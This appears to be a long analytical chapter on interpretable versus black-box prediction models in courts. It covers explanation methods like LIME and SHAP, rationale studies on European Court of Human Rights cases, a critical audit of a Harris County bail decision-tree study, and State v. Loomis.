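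Some people will still have conflicting forecasts. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns. Compared with a single point score, this reduced the share of non-returning prisoners wrongly predicted to return to prison from 43% to 28%, but it raised the share of returning prisoners whom the model missed from 17% to 31%.

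## Reading the model and testing explanations of black boxes

A tenant will want to know the reason for a forecast. If the model is interpretable, the tenant's lawyer can point to the calculation itself. For a black box, the lawyer needs a post-hoc explanation, produced afterwards by a separate method, and it may not match what the black box did. Rudin argues that nobody should rely on such explanations when the stakes are high.

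### Rudin's argument

The explanations Rudin has in mind are themselves models, simple ones that try to reproduce a black box's predictions. Her argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a readable explanation gave the same result as the black box in every possible case.
2. It could then replace the black box, and nobody would need the original.
3. If the black box really is too complex to read, every readable explanation must therefore differ from it in some cases.
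4. A user who doesn't know which cases those are can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, for example, is wrong about one person in ten.

The first three steps hold for a model that is too complicated to read. They don't rule out a faithful explanation of a simple but secret formula, since the owner could publish the formula. The fourth step is weaker because a user with access to both models can run them on the tenant's case and see whether the predictions match.

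Rudin's more serious objection is that an explanation model can match a black box's predictions while relying on different features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race among its features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

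The argument also doesn't cover explanations that aren't meant to reproduce the whole model. Suppose a random forest predicts that the landlord will win. The lawyer changes the notice from valid to defective and runs the forest again, and it predicts that the tenant will win. The statement "with a defective notice, the forecast would have been different" is exactly true of the forest, although it covers only one comparison. That is enough for a lawyer deciding which fact to investigate, but not for a judge who needs to rule out any improper influence on the forecast. Rudin accepts part of this point, since she agrees that many methods produce useful summaries of a model's predictions and objects mainly to calling those summaries explanations.

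A true but incomplete explanation can mislead. Rudin describes a method that highlights the parts of a photograph an image classifier used. The method highlighted almost the same areas for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Likewise, a lawyer who learns only that a forecast depended on the notice and the arrears doesn't know which side either fact helped.

### Why attribution methods disagree

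Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. LIME and SHAP are the best known. Suppose a black box makes these forecasts for an eviction case:

| Facts of the case | Tenant's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Neither a defective notice nor written repair reports | 30% |
| Written repair reports only | 40% |
| Defective notice only | 50% |
| Both | 80% |

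For a tenant with both facts, SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. The notice adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its contribution is 30. The repair reports add 10 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, so their contribution is 20. Together, the contributions add up to the full 50-point rise from 30% to 80%.

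LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the black box on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If it counts only copies with one fact changed, it gives the notice 40 points and the repair reports 30. LIME and SHAP give different numbers here because they measure different things, and neither has made an error. A user who sees only one set of numbers may not realise this.

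A reader can't tell from either pair of numbers that the two facts reinforce each other. A lawyer who subtracts the 20 points SHAP assigns to the repair reports would expect a 60% chance without them, but the black box predicts 50%.

A dishonest developer could also exploit the altered copies, which often contain combinations that no real case would have, such as a tenant who owes nothing but has more than three months' arrears. The developer's program could recognise such combinations and apply a harmless rule to them, while using race to score real people. LIME would then mostly describe the harmless rule. The usual versions of SHAP have the same weakness, because they also run the model on artificial combinations. An opponent who receives only the explanations might never discover that the program uses race.

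### Expert review of rationales from Human Rights Court cases

For a model that reads text, the explanation is often a rationale, a set of input passages that supposedly led to the prediction. Namazov and colleagues tested whether such rationales make sense to lawyers. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a small language model pretrained on legal texts, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 score of 0.77 on their balanced set of cases.

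They then extracted rationales with two methods. MaRC searches for short, connected passages that preserve the prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. ISR scores words with seven attribution methods, including LIME and one that assigns random scores. For each case, it picks the method and length that produce the passage whose removal changes the prediction most.

The researchers measured faithfulness, or how far the prediction really depended on the passages, in two ways. Leaving aside a rule for negative values, the formulas are

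sufficiency = (p_rationale − p_blank) / (p_full − p_blank)

comprehensiveness = (p_full − p_removed) / (p_full − p_blank)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to its original prediction. The subscripts stand for the rationale alone, a blank text, the full text, and the text with the rationale removed. If the probability is 0.9 with the full text, 0.5 with a blank text, and 0.8 with the rationale alone, sufficiency is 0.75. Namazov and colleagues also measured how well the model classified cases from the rationales alone and from the text without them.

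| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 with the rationale alone | F1 without the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Higher values are better in every column except the last. MaRC leads clearly on the two faithfulness measures. However, the model classified cases best from the passages chosen by attention weights, the numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each word. Removing LIME's passages hurt classification the most. When the researchers deleted the highest-scoring words and retrained the model, attention weights did best and ISR beat MaRC. Which explanation looks most faithful therefore depends on the measure.

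For the legal review, one expert read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five of the right to a fair trial and five of the right to private and family life. The expert knew the outcome and marked the passages that supported it. A second expert then judged 30 sets of passages, one per case from each of MaRC, ISR and the first expert. The second expert saw only the passages and decided whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one.

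ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on". The expert wrote of one set, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long continuous passages that kept the order of events. These totaled 3,959 tokens, compared with 5,183 for MaRC, and the second expert found them far more sufficient.

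Ten cases rated by one expert are limited evidence, but an earlier round with several experts gave a similar result. On five other cases, the majority found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Namazov and colleagues also tried replacing the expert with language models. The best agreement with the expert was a kappa of 0.40, which is too uncertain to rely on because its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71.

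The fragments may appear because the classifier relies on word patterns with no legal meaning, or because the extraction methods cut sentences in the wrong places. MaRC's high faithfulness scores suggest that the classifier does respond to such fragments, at least in part. A current language model would write its reasons in full sentences, and lawyers would probably find them more convincing. That wouldn't make them more faithful, because a model can write a good legal argument that played no part in its prediction.

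Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, tried to explain models' predictions by precedent, since lawyers reason from earlier cases. They estimated how much each training case influenced a prediction and compared this with the precedents relevant to the judge's decision. The highest correlation was 0.18. Models that predicted outcomes better did not necessarily use precedent more as judges do. The model with the best F1 score, 0.68, had an overall correlation of only 0.085, while the model with the worst F1 score, 0.64, had an overall correlation of 0.137.

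That correlation of 0.18 is for all earlier cases with the same outcome in which applicants had relied on the same articles. For precedents the judge had cited, no correlation was above 0.013, but these correlations were bound to be low. If a judge cites two of 8,000 training cases, the correlation can't exceed about 0.03, even for a model that relies on those two more than on any others. Explaining predictions by precedent may also make users too trusting. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, 2024) found that people relied more on incorrect recommendations when the explanation included examples, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

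### Whether people use a readable model better

An interpretable model avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but its users may still not notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model had either two features or eight. The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

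People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following them would have improved their estimates.

To test error correction, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high.

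| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correction of the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical American levels | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse with visible weights, but no significant difference with the warning |

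Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed more accurately than the others, so they may have anchored on its excessive price. But the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which did not include this guess, so distraction is the better-supported explanation.

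These results suggest two easy precautions for the eviction model, neither of which requires a black box. Lawyers could write down their own estimate before seeing the forecast, and the software could flag any case whose combination of features is rare among the 300 rulings.

The participants were members of the public valuing apartments, so lawyers might behave differently. Reading the weights clearly helped the researchers, who chose the apartment because they could see that the model would overvalue its bathrooms. Someone who examines a model before it is used may therefore gain more from readable weights than someone handling one case after another.

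Explanations can help when people are able to check the reasoning themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI system suggested an answer to every question and was right on six of the ten.

| What people saw | Accepted correct suggestions | Corrected wrong suggestions | Overall accuracy |
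|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people with a language model's explanation beat the 60% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, and even they failed to correct more than half of the errors. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The law-test questions contained everything needed to check the answer, but a forecast of a future ruling can't be checked this way. Each group also had only 20 people.

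Experiments with legal professionals have mostly tested whether they follow algorithms, not whether readable algorithms help them more. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 bail cases. In about half, the judge received a simple point score, the Public Safety Assessment, along with its recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of these cases, compared with 69.9% when the judge hadn't seen it. The judge's error rate didn't change. The trial shows that a simple score doesn't necessarily improve decisions, but it included no black box, so it can't show whether a readable score works better than an unreadable one.

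Rudin favors readable scores in court partly because COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who could see the formula would know to consider the charge separately. Whether this improves the decision depends on how the judge weighs the charge. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research that found judges already give the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk defendants with minor charges and treat low-risk defendants with serious charges as dangerous. A second study in the review found that some of its 62 judges did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of risk.

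Legal professionals may also follow advice from models they can't read. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with legal or police experience. When forecasting reoffending, respondents gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge, although they said they distrusted algorithms. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges in real courts often override risk scores and that the scores have had modest effects at most.

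### What a readable model can hide

Even a careful reader can misinterpret a weight, most often by treating it as a causal effect. In the invented eviction data, tenants won 45 of the 120 cases with written repair reports and 45 of the other 180. A logistic regression with this feature alone gives it a weight of 0.59, which multiplies the odds of winning by 1.8. Suppose 100 of the tenants had help from a housing adviser, and 70 of them reported repairs in writing, compared with 50 of the 200 without an adviser. Suppose also that tenants with an adviser won half of their cases and the others won a fifth, whether or not they had reported repairs in writing. These numbers produce the same totals, but the weight would then reflect the advisers' help, and reporting repairs in writing would not improve a tenant's chances. The weight would still be useful for forecasting as long as advised tenants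 remained more likely to send written reports.

A correlated feature can even reverse a weight's sign. Suppose the coder also records whether the council inspected the property:

| | Repairs reported in writing | No written report |
|---|---|---|
| Council inspected | Tenant won 40 of 90 (44%) | Tenant won 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Council did not inspect | Tenant won 5 of 30 (17%) | Tenant won 35 of 160 (22%) |
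| All cases | Tenant won 45 of 120 (38%) | Tenant won 45 of 180 (25%) |

Written reports seem to help tenants overall, because inspections usually follow a report and tenants win more often after an inspection. Within each row, however, tenants with a written report did slightly worse. Adding the inspection to the regression therefore changes the weight on written reports from 0.59 to about −0.3. The standard error is about 0.36, so the weight could easily be positive in a different sample. It would be wrong to read the negative weight as evidence that courts punish tenants for complaining. The eight-feature model used by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had the same problem. Its weight on the total number of rooms was negative because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and they suspect that this confused some participants.

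Decision trees have no weights to misread, but they quickly become too large to read as a whole. A tree with three questions on every path has up to eight leaves, and one with six has up to 64. A tenant could follow the six answers that led to one forecast, but someone checking whether similar tenants get consistent forecasts would have to compare paths across a tree of up to 63 questions.

The features can also be open to dispute. For a tenant with written repair reports, low arrears and a notice that misspells the tenant's name, the penalised eviction model gives a 62% chance if the coder records the notice as defective and 33% otherwise. Everyone can check the arithmetic, but it can't settle whether the misspelling invalidates the notice, which may be the main question before the court. Legal experts can disagree even about simpler categories. Namazov and colleagues needed twelve pilot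 cases to agree on rules for deciding when a passage supports an outcome. When several experts then applied the rules to ISR's passages, their agreement was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Contesting a visible error

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that people can at least challenge the errors they can see. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) argues that an explanation should let people contest a system's decision. That argument supports publishing a model's inputs as well as its formula, since many errors are mistakes in the data. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake on their form. With three inputs, as in the penalised eviction model, the figure is about 3%. A black box with three inputs would have the same advantage,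 because it comes from the small number of inputs.

Being able to read the formula also helps a lawyer challenge a forecast. Suppose the coder wrongly recorded a tenant's defective notice as valid. With a black box, the tenant's lawyer could ask the owner to correct the entry and run the program again. With the eviction model, the lawyer can calculate the new forecast without the owner's help. The lawyer can also object to the formula itself, for instance because it counts high arrears against a tenant even when the notice is defective.

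People may also be better at finding errors in litigation than the apartment experiments suggest. Those participants received a flat fee and lost nothing by missing a mistake, while a tenant's lawyer has a strong reason to look for one. But this incentive only helps if someone is there to object. In the Los Angeles debt cases, the defendants had not responded to the claims, so probably nobody would have challenged a visible error in a model.

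## An audit of one study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas

In Harris County, magistrates decide whether some people arrested for misdemeanors get a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or a secured bond, which keeps them in jail until they pay. Manchanda and colleagues fitted small decision trees to these decisions and concluded that magistrates generally behave like algorithms. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree that used at most five questions per case matched at least 85% of the decisions. However, the researchers had first removed the cases that all their best trees got wrong, and they describe no test on new cases.

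### From 531,921 cases to 22,361

Most people arrested for misdemeanors in the county never see a magistrate about bail. Under a 2019 court settlement, the ODonnell consent decree, the county releases them automatically on a "general order bond". The study concerns the six groups that still need a magistrate's decision, including people accused of family violence, repeat drunk driving or a new offence while awaiting trial.

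| Cases kept at each step | Number |
|---|---|
| All misdemeanors and felonies, January 2020 to January 2025 | 531,921 |
| No general order bond | 170,757 |
| Outcome of the bail hearing available | 90,429 |
| First decision in each case only | 64,803 |
| Decided at a hearing, not on paper | 30,159 |
| No hold, deferred adjudication or missing value | 22,361 |

Keeping only the first decision was a good precaution against leakage, because later events such as a revoked bond could not affect the features. The next step is harder to defend because it filtered cases by their outcome. To study the magistrates' own judgment rather than the pretrial staff's, the researchers removed 34,644 cases in which the county's staff had found someone eligible for a personal bond and the magistrate had agreed on paper. Suppose the staff recommend release for 100 people with no criminal record. The magistrate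 agrees on paper in 90 cases, hears the other ten and refuses eight of them a personal bond. The dataset would then show eight refusals in ten cases, although 92 of the 100 people got a personal bond.

Personal bonds make up only 17.5% of the final dataset. The court-appointed monitors of the decree, Garrett, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Pretrial Reform in Harris County*, report that magistrates granted them in 79% of misdemeanor bail hearings in 2022 and 62% in 2024. The trees therefore describe the cases left after most of the easy grants, not the magistrates' bail decisions in general. (Brandon Garrett and Songman Kang worked on both the study and the monitors' report.)

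A hold means that another authority wants the person kept in custody. The researchers say that their last filter excluded cases with any existing hold, yet immigration holds still appear in the tree for one magistrate and among the most important features for another. The researchers do not explain why.

The magistrates averaged about 1,000 cases each, but counts reported with two of the findings imply that the one labelled Judge 9 had only about 295, almost the same as in the invented eviction data. Magistrates granted an average of at most about 186 personal bonds each, and the program could choose from 324 categorical features, so there were about 0.6 events per feature.

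### How the researchers fitted the trees

The procedure had three steps:

1. For each magistrate, the researchers found the Rashomon set of trees with a depth of at most five. They kept every tree whose score, meaning its error plus a penalty of 0.005 for each leaf, was within 1% of the best.
2. They removed every case that all of these trees got wrong, which they call "unexplainable". These were 2% to 33% of each magistrate's cases and about 18% overall.
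3. They searched for the optimal tree on the remaining cases, again with a depth of at most five but with a penalty of only 0.001 per leaf.

The tolerance in the first step is narrow. If the best tree scores 0.300, the set includes only trees that score 0.303 or lower. Judge 9's set had only seven trees, while Judge 1's had 1,188. An "unexplainable" case is therefore one that every tree in a particular group of similar trees misclassified, and a reasonable rule outside that group might still explain it. A wider tolerance would add trees, which could reduce the number of unexplainable cases but never increase it.

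The penalty in the third step is too small to limit the tree's size much. The researchers used class balancing, which gives the two outcomes equal total weight in training. For a magistrate with 1,000 cases and 175 personal bonds, classifying one more personal bond correctly lowers the weighted error by 1/(2 × 175), or 0.0029. That is more than the 0.001 penalty, so the program would add a leaf to classify a single such case correctly. Judge 2's tree has all 32 leaves that a depth of five allows, with fewer than 20 cases in each, and the researchers acknowledge that it is overfitted.

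### Accuracy before the removal

Measured on all of each magistrate's cases, the accuracy of the best tree for that magistrate ranged from 61% for Judge 11 to 99% for Judge 10, with a median of 78%. Always predicting a secured bond would be right in 82.5% of the pooled cases, and only eight of the 21 trees scored higher than that. The proper baseline for each tree is the percentage of that magistrate's cases in which a secured bond was set, which the researchers show in a chart but do not list. The 99% accuracy of Judge 10's tree would be unimpressive if that magistrate almost always set a secured bond.

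A tree can score below the baseline and still have learned something, because class balancing makes it sacrifice some accuracy on secured bonds to find more of the personal ones. The table compares the constant guess with an invented tree that gets 78% of each outcome right:

| For 825 secured and 175 personal bonds | Always predict secured | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| Secured bonds predicted correctly | 825 | 644 |
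| Personal bonds predicted correctly | 0 | 137 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78% |

This tree clearly distinguishes the two outcomes better than the constant guess does. But 181 of its 318 predictions of a personal bond are wrong, so a defence lawyer could not rely on them. The researchers report balanced accuracy only for the trees fitted after the removal, so it is unclear how much the original trees had learned.

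### What the removal does to the score

If a tree is right on 78 of 100 cases and a researcher deletes 18 of its errors, its accuracy becomes 78/82, or 95%, although the tree has not changed. Every tree in the Rashomon set got every removed case wrong, so the removal can only raise their scores. The article gives exact accuracies after the removal for four magistrates. The last column shows what share of the cases the researchers would have to delete, all of them errors, to produce the whole increase without improving the tree:

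| Magistrate | Best tree on all cases | Optimal tree after the removal | Deletion that would explain the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 78% | 84.4% | 8% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 77.5% | 10% |
| Judge 4 | 66% | 91.8% | 28% |
| Judge 16 | 83% | 92.5% | 10% |

All four shares lie within the 2% to 33% that the researchers removed, so deletion could account for most or all of the increase.

The headline result looks much weaker when the removed cases count as errors. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining cases and the researchers removed 18%, it matches about 70% of all cases, unless it gets some of the removed ones right. That is below the pooled baseline. Even on the remaining cases, 85% is only slightly better than always predicting a secured bond, because the removal hardly changed the mix of outcomes. The balanced accuracies are stronger evidence. At 92.9% for Judge 4 and 93.1% for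 Judge 16, they show that those two trees separate the outcomes well on the cases they were fitted to.

The same procedure could find an "algorithm" in random decisions. If a magistrate decided 1,000 cases by coin toss, the best trees might each fit 600 of the outcomes by luck and all be wrong on the same 300 cases. Once the researcher removed those 300, each tree would be right on 600 of 700 cases, or 86%. To check for this, a researcher could shuffle the outcomes among each magistrate's cases and repeat all three steps. If the shuffled data also gave accuracies around 85%, the original result would be no evidence that magistrates follow rules. Manchanda and colleagues report no such check.

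### No sign of held-out cases

The scores also appear to come from the training cases. According to the appendix, the researchers evaluated the first set of trees "on the original data", and they mention no held-out cases for the optimal trees either.

Splitting the remaining cases into training and test sets would not solve the problem, because whether a case is removed depends on what the magistrate decided. Nobody can know before a hearing whether the decision will be unexplainable. A fair test would set aside each magistrate's latest cases at the start, carry out every step on the earlier ones, and score the tree on all the cases set aside.

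Testing on the latest cases matters because the magistrates' practice has changed. By 2025, the share of hearings that ended in a personal bond had fallen to 51%. *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026) describes two state laws that restrict release without cash, one from 2021 and one from 2025. Garrett and colleagues found that some magistrates cited recent changes in state law when refusing personal bonds, a practice the monitors consider a violation of the decree. In October 2026, a federal judge refused to end the decree, but trees fitted to decisions made before mid-January 2025 may no longer describe how the magistrates decide.

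### The hand review of removed cases

The researchers had a reason for removing cases. If a magistrate relied on a fact that the table lacks, a tree may wrongly attribute the decision to a feature that it does have. To find out whether this had happened, they read the records of 100 removed cases and traced all of them to one of three causes:

- **Form errors:** in one case, the magistrate's comments argued against a personal bond but the data recorded one. Someone had ticked several boxes for the type of bond.
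- **Events outside the county:** one defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which the magistrate knew but the database did not include.
- **Details of the case:** two defendants faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and got a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and did not.

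If the 100 cases were a random sample, 100 out of 100 would make it unlikely that more than about 3% of the removed cases had some other cause. But the third category is so broad that almost any case could fit it, since every assault has details that a table leaves out. The researchers report no similar review of cases that the trees got right. A better test would mix removed and kept cases and have someone classify them without knowing which were which. If the kept cases had as many missing details, those details would not explain why the trees failed.

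Removing only the errors found using trees also corrects the data selectively, because a wrongly ticked box remains if the false outcome matches a tree's prediction.

The third category creates a deeper problem for the study's main question, whether magistrates follow fixed rules or weigh the circumstances of each case. A magistrate who treats a more violent assault more severely is weighing the circumstances, so it is partly circular to remove such cases as noise and then find that the rest fit simple rules. The procedure still worked well for finding bad records. It led the researchers to real form errors and showed the county what to start recording.

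### Agreement within and between magistrates

To test consistency, the researchers took a case, found two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate, and compared the outcomes. They did this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same outcome 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. The researchers describe 55% as close to random guessing and conclude that a defendant's chances depend heavily on who hears the case.

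Random decisions can match more than 50% of the time, however. If every magistrate granted personal bonds at random in 17.5% of cases, any two outcomes would match 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). By that standard, 76% is only slightly better than chance, and 55% is worse. Differences in overall leniency can also create a gap between the two figures, even if no magistrate treats particular facts consistently. If one magistrate grants bonds at random in 10% of cases and another in 40%, two outcomes match 67% of the time on average when they come from the same magistrate and 58% when they come from different ones. Such a difference in leniency would still be unfair to defendants with similar cases, but it would not show that the magistrates follow different rules.

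The researchers made these comparisons after deleting the decisions that least fitted each magistrate's usual pattern. Deleting them makes each magistrate look more consistent, and probably also widened the gap.

The magistrates also heard different kinds of cases. A program that predicted the magistrate from a case's features had a balanced accuracy of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for chance. Immigration holds, poverty and certain offences were among the features that differed most between magistrates. The researchers think this had little effect on their main results, but acknowledge that most of their strongest rules about disagreement use these features.

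One of those rules is that Judges 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. This figure compares the predictions of their trees, because no case went to both magistrates. The reported numbers imply that the two sets of trees disagreed in about 56% of all cases. If each magistrate had granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases, they could have disagreed in at most 35%. Class balancing may explain the excess, because it makes trees predict personal bonds more often than magistrates grant them.

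In another test, the researchers applied each magistrate's trees to other magistrates' cases. Judge 16's trees were wrong on about 6% of Judge 16's own cases but on far more of the cases decided by Judges 1 and 8. Error would rise somewhat even if all three followed the same rule, because the trees were fitted to Judge 16's outcomes and not the others'. A fair comparison would use new cases from all three.

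### What the trees revealed

Readable models helped most clearly in this study with immigration holds. Judge 17's tree showed that people with such a hold tended to get a personal bond, which seems surprising because another authority wants to detain them. The researchers then read the hearing forms and found the likely reason, which was that the magistrate expected that authority to deal with the person. With a random forest, a researcher could have changed the hold in the input and seen the forecast change, but only after suspecting that the hold mattered.

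A black box could have done some of the other work. A forest tested on held-out cases would also have flagged surprising decisions for someone to check, including those with form errors. The researchers ranked the features using boosted trees, which are also a black box, and found age important for all 21 magistrates, the number of previous warrants for 19, and whether the defendant was African American for 12.

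The result for race deserves further investigation, but it is not proof that 12 magistrates discriminate. The researchers deliberately overfitted the boosted trees, reasoning that they had already removed the noise, so a feature can look important because it helped a model memorise individual cases. Race may also be correlated with facts missing from the table. Repeating the ranking on shuffled outcomes would show how important each feature looks by chance.

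### What the trees cannot show about reasons

Even an accurate tree does not show how a magistrate reached a decision. Two of the trees in Judge 17's Rashomon set fit the decisions about equally well, but one splits on age and the other on whether the person has a medical condition. The magistrate may have used either fact, both or neither.

A magistrate may also be following someone else's judgment. Suppose a magistrate always sets the type of bond the prosecutor requests, and prosecutors usually ask for secured bonds when the defendant is young and has several warrants. A tree based on age and warrants would predict the magistrate's decisions well, although the magistrate considered neither. The researchers had data on what prosecutors and public defenders requested, but do not list these requests among the features they built. Adding them would show whether age and warrants still help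 predict the decision once the requests are known.

The hearing forms give more direct evidence of magistrates' reasons, but they are incomplete. The decree requires magistrates to explain secured bonds, in writing or aloud, but not personal bonds. Garrett and colleagues found that most rulings showed care, but that magistrates often did not record whether the defendant was poor, which the decree makes central to the decision. That entry was blank in 39% of hearings in 2022 and 24% in 2025.

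## What accountability in court asks of a model

A lawyer who uses a forecast to advise a client answers only to that client, but when a court uses one, the person who loses needs a way to challenge it. The accountability argument sets out several requirements, only some of which call for an interpretable model. The person who loses must be able to check the facts entered about them, contest the rule that turned those facts into a score, and obtain reasons for the decision. The judge must be able to defend the result and know when to set the score aside.

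| Requirement | What meets it | Is an interpretable model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the inputs | A copy of every entry and a way to correct it | No, though having fewer features makes the check easier |
| Contest the rule's accuracy | Test results on new cases | No |
| Contest the rule's legality | Knowledge of whether and how a feature affects the score | Not if someone can test the program thoroughly |
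| Obtain reasons | A true account of the calculation, and the judge's legal grounds | Yes for the full calculation, but no model supplies the legal grounds |
| Own the result | Knowledge of which facts the score ignores | No, but seeing the weights helps |

If a clerk wrongly records that a tenant owes more than three months' rent, the tenant needs to see that entry, whatever model the court uses. Accuracy is also separate from readability. The weights of the penalised eviction model do not show how often its forecasts are wrong, and a court could publish error rates for a neural network as easily as for a decision tree.

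Suppose a tenant objects that a model unlawfully uses the courthouse as one of its 12 yes-or-no features. If the model is linear, the tenant can look up the courthouse's weight. If it is a random forest, an expert has to run the program, but can test all 4,096 possible combinations of features. These form 2,048 pairs that differ only in the courthouse. If the forecast is the same within every pair, the expert has proved that the courthouse has no direct effect, without reading the trees. Testing every combination would be impossible for a model with 130 inputs. Even one exact amount, such as the rent owed in pounds, would limit the expert to testing selected values. One of the usual reasons for insisting on a readable model is therefore weaker when the data is a small table of coded features.

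A court has to give legal reasons for its decision. A weight of 1.2 for a defective notice explains part of the model's forecast, but it doesn't explain why the law favours the tenant.

### Secrecy and complexity

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. The penalised eviction model consists of only four numbers, but a company could keep them secret and sell the forecasts. A court could solve this problem completely by ordering the company to disclose the numbers, if necessary only to the tenant's lawyer and under a duty of confidentiality. Nobody can follow TabPFN's calculation, and a disclosure order wouldn't help because anyone can already download the model.

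Secrecy and complexity are separate issues, though opponents of disclosure sometimes treat them as one. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* responds to two commentators, Levey and Hagemann, who argue that transparency rules cannot work because machine-learning systems are black boxes, and that such rules undermine trade secrets. The first objection applies only to complex models, and even those can be tested once disclosed. The second is weak for a model fitted to a few hundred published rulings, because most of the commercial value is in coding the rulings. A competitor who fitted a penalised logistic regression to the same coded rulings, with the same penalty, would get the same formula.

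### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He denied taking part in the drive-by shooting that prosecutors linked to the car. A report prepared for sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three scales. When ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

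In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. Loomis had argued that the secrecy of COMPAS, the tool that produced his risk scores, violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Its developer, Northpointe, did not disclose how it weighted the factors. The court answered that Loomis had the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers it listed about his criminal history, such as his number of arrests. He could also argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

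This let Loomis see some of the inputs but not the formula. If the report had listed 12 arrests when he had 10, he could have corrected the number, but he could not have calculated whether the correction would lower his score. He could still question the accuracy of COMPAS, and he cited a 2007 study for California's prison department that had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although its violence score fell short of the conventional standard. Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population.

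The secrecy mattered more to Loomis's objection about gender. He claimed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the program only compared each person with others of the same gender. Nobody in the courtroom could check who was right, yet the court held that the use of gender promoted accuracy. An expert with a copy of the program could have changed the gender in Loomis's file and compared the scores, however complex the formula was.

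The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores has to include five warnings:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how the scores are calculated.
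- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- The comparison group is a national sample, with no validation in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
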